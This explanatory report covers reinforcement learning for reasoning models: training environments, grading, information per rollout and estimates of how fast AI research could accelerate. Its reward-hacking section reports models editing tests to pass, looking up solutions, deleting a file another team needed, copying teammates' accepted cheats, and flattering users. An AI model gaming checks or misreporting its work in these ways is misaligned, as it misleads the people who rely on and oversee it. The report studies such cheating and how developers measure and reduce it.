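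Tasks that involve tools may leave more room for new abilities, because an agent can use what it finds in one search to choose the next. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. On 100 questions that needed two searches in sequence, the trained model solved five that the base model had failed in all 64 attempts, and failed one that the base model had solved. Fine-tuning on worked examples of the same training problems instead reduced the number of questions solved at least once in 64 attempts, from 77 to 73. But a five-to-one split could easily arise by chance, and on 100 mathematics problems the trained model gained three and lost three.

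Developers can also help the model get started on problems it never solves on its own. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used a teacher's guidance on a few such problems until some rollouts succeeded and reinforcement learning could take over. This raised pass@256 more consistently than ordinary training did, though some of the new ability came from the teacher.

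### Choosing among existing strategies

Cheng and colleagues used a language model to classify the strategies in 16 responses to each of 240 questions, before and after training. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. On one programming problem, all 16 of the base model's responses compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's responses used a faster binary search.

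Those strategies may not be new to the model. If a base model uses a strategy 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance that it won't appear in any of 16 responses. A second set of 16 base responses would also contain some strategies missing from the first, so the 12.7% overstates the effect of training.

Cheng and colleagues' theory goes further and shows that coverage can grow with no new strategies at all. In their simplified model, a language model first picks a strategy from a fixed list and then carries it out. Training makes the strategies that worked on the training problems more likely, and this preference carries over to problems that the model represents in a similar way. In the long run, the model uses only the strategies that training favoured most and keeps its original preferences among them. Its chance of picking a strategy that works on a new problem becomes

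P(favoured and works) ÷ P(favoured)

where both probabilities come from the base model.

Suppose the base model picks strategy A 0.05% of the time, B 0.95% and C 99%, and only A works. If training stops the model from picking C and keeps the ratio of A to B the same, the chance of picking A rises to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95), or 5%. If the model always carries out A correctly, pass@1024, the chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,024 attempts, rises from 40% to nearly 100%. Now suppose that only C works on another problem, and the base model picks it 2% of the time. The base model would almost certainly solve it within 1,024 attempts, but the trained model never would because it no longer picks C. Pass@1024 is most sensitive to problems that a model solves about once in a thousand attempts.

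The theory shows that wider coverage does not by itself prove that training has created a new strategy. It cannot show that training never creates one, because it assumes a fixed list of strategies.

The same mechanism could explain why training on mathematics helps with some other tasks and harms others. The Qwen model's score on a reading-comprehension test rose from 12% to 54%, while its score on following instructions fell from 66% to 60%. Its score on a tool-use test fell from 31% to 23%, but Gemma's rose from 43% to 53% after the same training. In one tool-use task, the trained Qwen model made the correct call, then invented further exchanges and repeated the call, which made the response wrong. Fine-tuning on worked mathematics solutions did more damage, lowering Gemma's scores on all 14 tests outside mathematics and Qwen's on ten. The theory predicts this kind of difference, because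 reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that works on the training problems, while fine-tuning strengthens only the ones in the examples.

For forecasting, whether training adds abilities or brings out existing ones matters less on long tasks. If a model can already do each step some of the time, making it more reliable can let it complete tasks it almost never could before. A model that gets each of ten steps right 20% of the time completes all ten about once in ten million attempts. If training raises the rate for each step to 90%, the model completes all ten 35% of the time.

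### From small models to frontier systems

The studies that found shrinking coverage used models of at most 32 billion parameters, and the training runs that Yue and Cheng did themselves lasted a few hundred steps. Companies train larger models for more steps, thousands in Microsoft AI's case.

The companies' own coverage results are encouraging but limited. Meta reports that pass@1 and pass@16 both rose steadily on Muse Spark's training problems, and concludes that training made the model more reliable without reducing the diversity of its reasoning. But 16 attempts may be too few to reveal a loss. In Cheng and colleagues' AIME 2024 results, pass@16 rose from 51% to 67% even though pass@1024 fell. Cursor found that training improved both Composer 2's average result and its best result over several attempts, and suggests that the model was learning new ways to solve problems, but both would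 also improve if training made rare solutions more common.

Research mathematics provides evidence from much more capable systems. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The models had no existing proof to memorise, and a proof-checking program verified theirs, so neither recall nor a lucky answer can explain the result. Pretraining may still limit what these systems can do, but it does not restrict them to problems that people have already solved.

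Such results cannot show whether reasoning training added the ability. A new proof may combine known techniques in an order that the base model could already produce, though extremely rarely. OpenAI's pretraining had also improved sharply by then, and longer thinking and better tools may have contributed. Separating these causes would require giving the base model the same tools and a very large number of attempts at the same problems.

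OpenAI's earlier models are better evidence of how long the gains can last. If SemiAnalysis is right that o1, o3 and GPT-5 were all built on GPT-4o's base model, then either that model already had enough unused ability to account for all the progress up to GPT-5, or later training added some.

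## Will suitable tasks and reliable grading run out?

Even if a base model has plenty of unused ability, developers need suitable tasks and a reliable way to grade the attempts to bring it out. For contest mathematics, a list of problems and answers is enough. Training a model to do office work or long programming projects takes far more preparation, so developers could run short of suitable tasks or reliable grading before they run short of chips.

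### What a training environment contains

For Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers in early 2026. They describe an environment as the set of actions a model can take, plus whatever those actions affect, such as files or a simulated website. Each task adds an instruction and a grader. In a copy of Airbnb's website, for example, the model can click and type, a task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on certain dates, and the grader checks the answer. A copy like this can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has just one, such as fixing a bug in a particular version of a program.

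A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complicated product like Slack can cost $300,000. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A developer who wants exclusive use pays four or five times as much.

Training a model on a task may cost more than buying the task. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 rollouts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480. Using the task in five training runs brings the total to $2,400. Developers probably pay less than $15 per million tokens to run their own models. Mechanize also sells environments, so it benefits if buyers decide that cheap tasks waste money.

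Tasks that a model always or never solves waste this compute, since they give no training signal. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. If every rollout fails, the task may be impossible, and the developer can rule this out only by having a person solve it without help. One interviewee suggested including some tasks at 0% anyway, because they can become learnable as the model improves, and dropping tasks once the pass rate reaches about 70%. Developers therefore need a steady supply of harder tasks.

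### Can supply keep up?

Developers can afford many more tasks. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. At $2,000 each, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks, and by Mechanize's estimate the compute to train on them would cost another $1.2 billion. By comparison, OpenAI was projected to spend about $19 billion on research compute in 2026.

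Quality is harder to buy. Suppliers told Barber and Denain that they could find experts fairly easily but struggled to manage them, check their work and make sure they weren't using a language model to do it. One researcher at an AI developer complained of many useless environments that were just buggy copies of websites, quickly written by a model.

Demand has continued to grow. Halluminate, which builds environments for financial work, says it has annualised revenue in the mid-eight figures (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million, Counts Four Top U.S. AI Labs*). OOAK, which sells real business records for training agents, says its annualised revenue has passed $100 million (Dina, 2026, *Paris startup OOAK passes a $100m revenue run rate*).

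Models still do plenty of work badly. In August 2026, Halluminate tested seven leading models on 88 tasks from a simulated company acquisition, and the best averaged 51%. In one task, an agent had to revise a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes. Across the benchmark, agents often left out required changes or relied on outdated information.

But building such tasks may become more expensive. Halluminate's chief executive estimates that its environments have to double in complexity every six to eight months to remain useful for training, which is a factor of 2.8 to 4 a year. If the cost of each task rises in proportion, the same number of tasks will take up a roughly constant share of a budget that grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's compute spending does. He has a commercial interest in this estimate, but if it is about right, developers who want many more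 tasks as well as harder ones will need cheaper ways to make them.

### Tasks made by models

Having models write the tasks is the obvious way to cut the cost. In *ReSyn* (2026), a language model writes two programs for each environment, one that generates puzzles and one that checks solutions. This produced more than ten times as many environments as earlier work of the same kind. *Agent World Model* (2026) generated 1,000 environments with databases for agents that use tools, while two earlier sets built by people had three and five.

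Generating many environments is easier than making them work. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that only 48.6% of tasks in model-generated web environments were feasible before repairs. Training on the unrepaired environments would use about half the compute on rollouts that could not succeed. Three rounds of automatic checks and repairs raised the feasible share to 90.7%, and further rounds helped little.

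Tasks written by models can also be too easy. According to *AutoGym* (2026), when a model writes a task in a single pass, models of the same class can generally solve it, and the answer key often rests on a model's judgment. Both problems shrink if the generator starts from something known to be true. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) pairs each task with a program that first carries it out on the copied site, which proves that the task is possible and records the correct result. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes CLI-Gym, in which agents deliberately break working computer systems. Breaking a system is usually easier than repairing it, so a model can set repair tasks that it cannot yet do reliably.

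Developers can therefore replenish the supply of suitable tasks, and better models make this cheaper, though this may not hold for every kind of task. Automatic generation works best for puzzles, code and simple websites, where a program can verify the result. One supplier told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but that training on them transfers less well to other abilities, and the same may be true of puzzles. Tasks based on realistic office work still seem to need experts.

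### One bit per rollout

Longer tasks also give a model less to learn from per unit of compute, as Toby Ord argued in his October 2025 essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

In pretraining, the model finds out after every token whether it predicted correctly. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but context makes most tokens fairly predictable, so Ord estimates that each one supplies about 3 bits for most of training. In reasoning training with a right-or-wrong grade, the model finds out only whether the whole rollout succeeded. If the chance of success is p, the grade supplies on average

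H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit when p is 50%, and 0.14 bits when p is 2%.

| Training signal | Bits per million tokens |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, 3 bits per token | 3,000,000 |
| Rollouts of 10,000 tokens, half succeed | 100 |
| Rollouts of 1 million tokens, half succeed | 1 |
| Rollouts of 1 million tokens, 2% succeed | 0.14 |

Ord thinks that 10,000 tokens was a reasonable minimum for the longest rollouts of the o1 period, and that tasks at the limit of o3's ability needed about a million. Mechanize cites an Epoch AI estimate that model transcripts grow fivefold in length each year. At that rate, information per token would fall by 80% a year if the grading stayed the same.

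The number of bits is a poor guide to their value, though. V3's pretraining supplied about 44 trillion bits by Ord's estimate. R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts supplied at most 5.3 million bits about correctness, yet training on them raised the AIME score fivefold. Ord accepts that his figures are only upper limits on what a model can learn, and that knowing whether an attempt succeeded is far more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hastily written internet comment. The R1-Zero result also makes sense if training mostly selects among strategies the base model already has, because selecting a strategy takes much less information than learning a subject.

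In Ord's argument, the decline in information as rollouts get longer is what matters for how long the gains last. A constant disadvantage, even a large one, would not make returns diminish faster. If reasoning training always needed 10,000 times as much compute per bit, its curve would shift sideways on a logarithmic axis but keep its slope.

Partial credit can slow that decline. A grader with eight equally likely scores supplies 3 bits instead of 1. Ord notes that a 32-bit score could in theory supply 32 bits, but doubts that a model could use more than a few. Moving to a larger fixed number of scores gives a one-time gain, but a developer can keep adding checks as tasks get longer. A million-token rollout with 100 independent checkpoints could supply 100 bits, as much per token as a 10,000-token rollout with a single grade.

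There is some evidence that this works. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, small web agents learned faster and succeeded more often when rewarded for intermediate progress as well as for finishing. Cursor had a similar aim in telling Composer 2.5 which step of a long rollout had gone wrong. But someone has to decide what counts as progress, and an open-ended project may have several good routes that share few checkpoints.

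Barber and Denain report that developers also get more from successful rollouts by reusing them as training examples, which supply information at every token instead of one grade at the end.

Ord suspects that learning from so little information mainly limits how broadly a model improves. Reinforcement learning can take a model very far in one area without helping much elsewhere, as when DeepMind built a system that was superhuman at Go but could not play noughts and crosses. Progress on WeirdML did not speed up, which fits this suspicion. If he is right, developers will have to broaden models' abilities one training environment at a time. A single right-or-wrong grade will never provide more than one bit of information, but developers choose how many grades to give and on what range of work.

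### Grading work without an answer key

A rubric, which lists what a good response should contain, makes it possible to grade work that has no single correct answer. A second model, the judge, scores each response against the list. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) reports that OpenAI used this method to train several reasoning models to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. OpenAI also used rubrics to train Deep Research, its agent for writing research reports. Alibaba trained Qwen3 in more than 20 domains with three kinds of grader: fixed rules, judges with a reference answer and judges without one. More than 260 physicians helped write the rubrics for OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of medical answers.

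These cases show that training without an answer key is possible, but not how much it adds. Most measured successes involve something a computer can calculate. Google's AlphaChip, for instance, learned to lay out computer chips from a reward that combined wire length, congestion and density, and reduced wire length by 6.2% in one of Google's AI chips. Such a reward extends reinforcement learning beyond right-or-wrong answers, but engineers still had to experiment extensively to weight the three quantities. According to Patel and AJ, o1's largest gains over GPT-4o were in subjects with checkable answers, and models still did poorly on METR's tests of judgment in November 2026.

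An imperfect judge does the most damage on hard tasks. Suppose a judge passes every good answer and 5% of bad ones. If half of a model's answers are good, 95% of the rewarded answers are good, but if only 2% of its answers are good, that share falls to 29%.

Whether this ruins training depends on which bad answers the judge passes. If it passes them at random, each bad answer earns 0.05 on average and each good one earns 1, so training still pushes toward good answers, though with more noise. If it always passes one kind of bad answer, such as a confident summary of work the model never did, training rewards that kind as much as a good answer. In the 2% example, such answers would be more than twice as common as good ones. GPT-4o became sycophantic partly because OpenAI trained it on users' preferences, and users evidently liked flattery often enough for training to reinforce it.

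Patel and AJ expect reasoning models to make better judges because they can apply a rubric more carefully. Better models would therefore improve the training of their successors. This gain is most secure in mathematics, where a proof checker can grade an argument that no person has seen, as with OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture. Software is harder to grade than it looks, because tests can confirm that a program works but are little help in judging its design. In strategy or philosophy, a judge's accuracy is difficult to measure, so developers may not know when it has stopped improving.

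### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Patel and AJ describe a robot arm that engineers rewarded for raising the bottom of a red block. They expected the arm to stack the block on a blue one, but it turned the red block upside down instead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited a program's tests to make them pass. Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned models that looked up the solution in later versions of the code they were supposed to fix.

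Cheating that earns reward is worse than an ordinary grading error because training makes it more common. Suppose a model solves a task properly in 2 of 64 rollouts and cheats successfully in 4. Two-thirds of the reward goes to cheating, so the next batch will probably contain more of it. The score keeps rising, but a growing share of the compute trains the model to cheat. Hard tasks, which might teach a model something new, are the most vulnerable because honest successes on them are so rare.

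The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security start-up Gray Swan, is the best current comparison of how often finished models cheat. It uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The figures below for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

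| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest cheating rates among the 20 tested. Strong models evidently need not cheat often, and the variation among Google's models suggests that the details of training matter a good deal. But the test covers ordinary tasks given to finished models, so a low rate does not show how often the same model earned undeserved rewards during training, or how much work its developer had to do to prevent it.

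Models can cheat much more often when passing a check is all that counts, as in reinforcement learning. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on six leading models, using 20,111 agents. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, and the cheating carried over to new problems. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations.

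Developers cannot simply accept some cheating in exchange for harder tasks. In an Anthropic study from August 2026, cited by InternetUA, models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. Developers therefore need to test and repair each grader before a long training run, and Barber and Denain's interviewees said this takes many rounds.

Research can reduce the work of keeping grading reliable. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in programming tasks so that a computer can detect when an agent uses one. This makes cheating easy to measure, though it covers only loopholes that someone thought to plant. Anthropic cut reward hacking sharply in Claude 4 with better environments, clearer rewards and monitoring. Developers can therefore keep producing reliable rewards, but they have to keep improving their graders as models get better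 at finding faults in them. If grading falls behind, they will have to leave the longest and hardest tasks out of training first, even if they have compute to spare.

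## What is the returns parameter, and how has it been estimated?

Almost anything that could prolong the gains from reasoning training, including keeping graders reliable, takes research. The returns parameter, r, measures how much progress that research produces. Most published estimates are close to 1, the threshold above which progress would accelerate once AI systems do the research.

### The growth model

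Nearly all the estimates use a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe innovation in whole economies. Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much a developer can get out of a fixed amount of computing, and let R be research input, such as the number of researchers. Then, for some constant c,

growth rate of A = c R^λ A^(−β)

The exponent λ describes how much added effort speeds up progress. Doubling R multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. Economists usually put λ below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses 0.6, so twice as many researchers make progress about 50% faster. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. With R unchanged, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β.

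The returns parameter is r = λ/β. After A doubles, the developer must increase research input by a factor of 2^(1/r) to keep progress at the same rate. That means 41% more research if r is 2, or four times as much if r is 0.5.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R doubles too. That is more than enough if r is 2 and far too little if r is 0.5. In symbols, R = kA for some constant k, so

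growth rate of A = c k^λ A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up if r is above 1 (that is, if λ is larger than β), stays constant if r is exactly 1, and fades if r is below 1.

The pace of any acceleration depends on λ − β as well as on r. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.4 and each doubling of A takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. But a λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe if they duplicate any work. With Forethought's median values, including an r of 1.2, each doubling takes 97% as long as the last. Progress would then need about 66 doublings to become ten times as fast, which is more than Forethought thinks are possible for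 software. Forethought still expects rapid progress, mainly because it assumes a one-time speed-up (median eightfold) when AI takes over the research.

### Estimating r from two growth rates

If A and R have both grown at steady rates, r is easy to calculate. The growth rate of A stays constant only if the boost from rising effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding improvements:

λ × (growth rate of R) = β × (growth rate of A)

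Dividing gives

r = (growth rate of A) ÷ (growth rate of R)

This is why r is also the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. The formula holds only when growth is steady, so a sudden jump like the arrival of reasoning models can distort the result.

### Chess programs and other software

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gave estimates of r for five kinds of software. The best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers estimate how much each update improves its play. Epoch AI converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have improved play by the same amount, and measured research input by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. The resulting r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so a value slightly above 1 is still possible.

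The other four areas were computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming and SAT solvers, which look for ways to satisfy a set of logical conditions. For each, Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement over several years and used the number of people publishing relevant papers as the research input. All four median estimates were above 1, but none was significantly so, and Epoch AI gave them less weight than the chess result.

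Chess also fits the model better in one way, because Stockfish's gains reduce the compute needed to run the program, and the compute needed to run an AI researcher determines how many a company can operate. The computer vision data track the compute needed to train a model, and the reinforcement learning data track how much experience a model needs. But improving a chess program may have little in common with improving a language model.

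All these values are high by the standards of other research. A well-known estimate for the whole US economy is about 0.32.

### Forethought's adjustments

Forethought's first paper on the subject, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, compared rates of software improvement with the growth of research input in several areas. It put r between 1 and 4, according to Tadepalli's comparison of estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). In the follow-up, Davidson and Thomas Houlden started from Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision and corrected it step by step.

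| Change | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Efficiency of training computer vision models | 1.4 |
| × 2 | Cheaper training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| × 1.45 | The vision data leave out post-training | 4 |
| × 0.75 | Compute for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| × 9/16 | Some past gains came only from working at ever larger scales | 1.7 |
| − 0.5 | Software will be closer to its limits by 2030 | 1.2 |

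The final value is close to the first only because large corrections cancel out, and several of them are little more than guesses. The factor of 2, for example, is a compromise between 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity. Forethought gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for the final value. Without the allowance for post-training, the same steps give a median of about 0.8, on the other side of the threshold.

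### Estimates for language models

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI estimated r for language models in 2025, using pretraining efficiency as A and the number of people publishing papers as a proxy for R. Their central estimate was 1.89, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. They also estimated r for computer vision and reinforcement learning, and both intervals included values below 1.

The most recent estimate is Tadepalli's, from October 2026. Tadepalli argues that A should be the efficiency of running models, and starts from *The Price of Progress*, which found that better software cut the compute needed to reach a given score on GPQA Diamond by a factor of 3.2 a year. Because that figure comes from a few open-weight models over a short period, Tadepalli gives it half the weight and divides the other half among three estimates of training efficiency. The combined rate is 0.92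 a year in natural logarithms, or about 2.5-fold. Staff numbers at leading AI companies grew at 0.86 a year, or about 2.4-fold, so r is 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07.

| Estimate | What A measures | r | Range | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chess | Running efficiency | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Does not apply |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | Training efficiency | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Left out |
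| Ho and Whitfill, language models | Pretraining efficiency | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Left out |
| Forethought | Training efficiency, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Added as a rough factor |
| Tadepalli | Running and training efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Partly included |

Tadepalli also questions an assumption behind all these estimates, that enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. In Tadepalli's model, progress keeps accelerating only if AI becomes efficient fast enough and takes over the remaining human research tasks fast enough. Growth in METR's time horizons suggests that the task takeover condition is easier to meet. It held in 85% of simulations, while the efficiency condition held in 56% and both held in 49%. Tadepalli warns against treating the 49% as a probability, since it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence.

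These estimates concern a future in which AI does all or a growing share of the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI already contributes enough for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people. They calculate that it would if each extra point on the ECI made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers imply about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, though the figure has been rising. Two of the paper's authors call this calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026).

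### Would a shortage of chips stop the acceleration?

AI research needs both researchers and chips for experiments, and better software does not produce more chips. If the research requires large experiments, a company with millions of AI researchers might have most of them waiting for results. Progress could then slow even with r above 1.

Whether acceleration can last depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that if it replaces them easily, the threshold remains at r = 1. In an intermediate case, where doubling the researchers always helps but helps less without more chips, r multiplied by labour's share of research spending must exceed 1. Ho and Whitfill put that share at about a third, so r would have to exceed 3, and none of their central estimates is that high. If experiments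 are essential, acceleration cannot last unless improvements get easier to find as software advances.

Whitfill and Wu tried to determine which case applies using spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This implies an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, where anything above 1 means that researchers and compute can readily replace each other. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that an experiment of nearly that size became more expensive relative to salaries. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw compute, the elasticity was −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero and implies no substitution. The data cannot settle which result is right, because there are only 27 data points and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that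 research compute was always a third of training compute.

One reply is that experiments can be much smaller than the largest runs. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate from very small models and could get better at it. Forethought adds that compute for experiments limits post-training much less than pretraining. But small experiments can mislead in post-training too. Khatri and colleagues found that several changes that seemed to raise the performance ceiling in short runs had little effect on it when used in a better training recipe.

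Another reply is that progress could speed up greatly before chips became the limit. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a formula in which compute eventually limits progress. Under that formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would still make software progress about 30 times as fast. The shortage of chips is therefore a stronger argument against acceleration that continues indefinitely than against a few years of progress happening within months.

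### Can the data identify r?

Compute and research effort grew together over the period these estimates cover, so it is hard to tell how much the research achieved by itself. Chan and colleagues point out that this probably makes the estimates too high, because some improvements help only at large scale. Tadepalli cites an analysis of improvements between 2012 and 2023 that together made frontier training almost 7,000 times as efficient. Only a factor of about 2.6 did not depend on scale. That factor amounts to growth of 0.09 a year in natural logarithms, and dividing this by staff growth of 0.86 gives an r of just 0.1.

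The choice of research input matters almost as much. Tadepalli reports that research and engineering staff across the AI sector grow by only about 23% a year. Using sector-wide staff instead of staff at the leading companies would raise Tadepalli's r from 1.07 to about 4.4. Counting experimental compute as a research input would lower it to 0.8. Paper counts have a similar problem, because language models benefit from ideas from other fields, such as computer vision.

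Some errors make estimates of r too low. For example, most estimates omit post-training. The model may also fail at the rates of progress that matter here, because economists tested it on growth of only a few percent a year. Taken literally, it implies that unlimited researchers would make unlimited progress at once. In practice, some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and experiments take time.

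Defenders of the estimates accept most of this. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at several AI companies, call the evidence preliminary but argue that an intelligence explosion is plausible enough to prepare for. They want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research, which would help measure R. Tadepalli's simulations suggest that A matters more. In them, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether acceleration lasts, compared with 24% for all the other inputs combined.

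Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have learned most of what they can from the historical data and should run experiments. One experiment could give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each team improves an algorithm, which would directly test whether a shortage of chips holds back progress. Other experiments could measure how much of the progress in software comes from better data, as Patel and Han have since done with small models, or check whether the methods that work best in small training runs also work best in large ones. That last check would be very expensive, because a convincing test needs runs as large as those of the leading companies.

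## How do reasoning gains change estimates of the returns parameter?

Reasoning training can double an estimate of r or leave it almost unchanged, depending on how the estimator counts the gain. Suppose software efficiency, measured without reasoning training, triples every year while research input doubles. Tripling is 1.58 doublings, so r is about 1.6.

Ho and Berg's central estimate for the early reasoning models is a tenfold gain from reasoning training, or 3.32 doublings. If that gain arrived over two years, it adds 1.66 doublings a year and raises r to 3.2. If half of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from spending, adding only the other half gives an r of 2.4. If all of it came from software but such a gain is expected only once a decade, spreading it over ten years gives 1.9.

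| Treatment of the tenfold gain | Efficiency doublings a year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 1.58 | 1.6 |
| All of it, over two years | 3.25 | 3.2 |
| Half of it, over two years | 2.42 | 2.4 |
| All of it, over ten years | 1.92 | 1.9 |

These differences are large in practice. After efficiency doubles, keeping progress at the same pace takes 55% more research if r is 1.6, but only 24% more if r is 3.2.

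None of the four figures measures how productive research on reasoning was. If the input to that research grew tenfold a year, it doubled 6.6 times in two years, while efficiency doubled 3.3 times. In that case r within the field would be only 0.5, and the gain would have been large because the input grew enormously. At an r of 0.5, doubling efficiency again would take four times as much cumulative research, a poor return by the standards of the older work.

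### Why a jump breaks the formula

Dividing one growth rate by the other gives r only if efficiency grows steadily. Using the same symbols as before (A for efficiency, R for research input and β for how quickly improvements get harder to find), suppose that the growth rate of A is itself changing at a proportional rate x per year. The growth model then implies

r = (growth rate of A + x/β) ÷ growth rate of R

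The simple ratio is right only when x is zero. During a burst of progress, x is first positive and then negative, so the ratio depends on the period measured. If the whole tenfold gain falls within a single year, for example, the ratio for that year is 4.9.

Including x does not solve the problem, because the model cannot produce a sudden jump while research input grows smoothly. Suppose reasoning training had drawn on the same supply of ideas as everything else. With an r of 1.6 and Forethought's λ of 0.6, β is 0.38. A sudden tenfold gain would use up so many easy improvements that the exponential growth rate of efficiency should then fall by a factor of 10^0.38, or 2.4. Efficiency would grow about 1.6-fold a year instead of threefold.

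Reasoning models started higher and then improved faster than their predecessors. Some of that speed came from spending, and benchmark scores don't directly measure efficiency. Even so, the pattern looks more like a new field opening up (a rise in the model's constant c) than a lucky discovery in an existing one. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill assumed a constant rate of software progress because they had only an average to work with, but they noted that reasoning models might have marked an acceleration.

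### Is RL compute software or an input?

Estimators usually define better software as whatever improves a model without more training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this by combining many benchmarks into a capability score C and relating it to training compute F:

C = k log F + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute, which the study estimates from models that share a training recipe, and b is software quality. If F counts only pretraining compute, all the growth in RL compute is counted in b as better software.

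Adding RL compute to F changes very little in the early years. Training R1 took only 5.5% as much chip time as pretraining V3, and R1 scored 6.6 ECI points higher than V3. Raising F by 5.5% hardly changes its logarithm, so nearly the whole gain still counts as software progress. A second increase of the same size would bring a much smaller gain, because it would only double RL compute, whereas the first started from zero.

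A better method treats RL compute as a separate input with its own growth rate. In mathematics, ideas probably accounted for a fifth to a half of the growth in effective RL compute in the first year after o1. Applying those shares to the tenfold gain gives an r between 1.9 and 2.4. These shares don't include the original idea of rewarding only correct answers. Including it would raise r by an unknown amount.

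Distillation, in which a developer trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, causes a similar error. Anson Ho of Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Most estimates count only the student's compute, so the teacher's contribution looks like better software. Many open-weight reasoning models were trained on chains of thought from other reasoning models, and a dataset full of such models will make r look too high.

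### Higher running costs

Reasoning models use more compute per task, so a company that automates its research can run fewer AI researchers on its chips. If the model with the tenfold gain writes five times as many tokens, dividing ten by five leaves a twofold gain, and r falls from 3.2 to 2.1. This adjustment is rough because it assumes that saving training compute is worth the same as saving an equal amount of the compute used to run the model.

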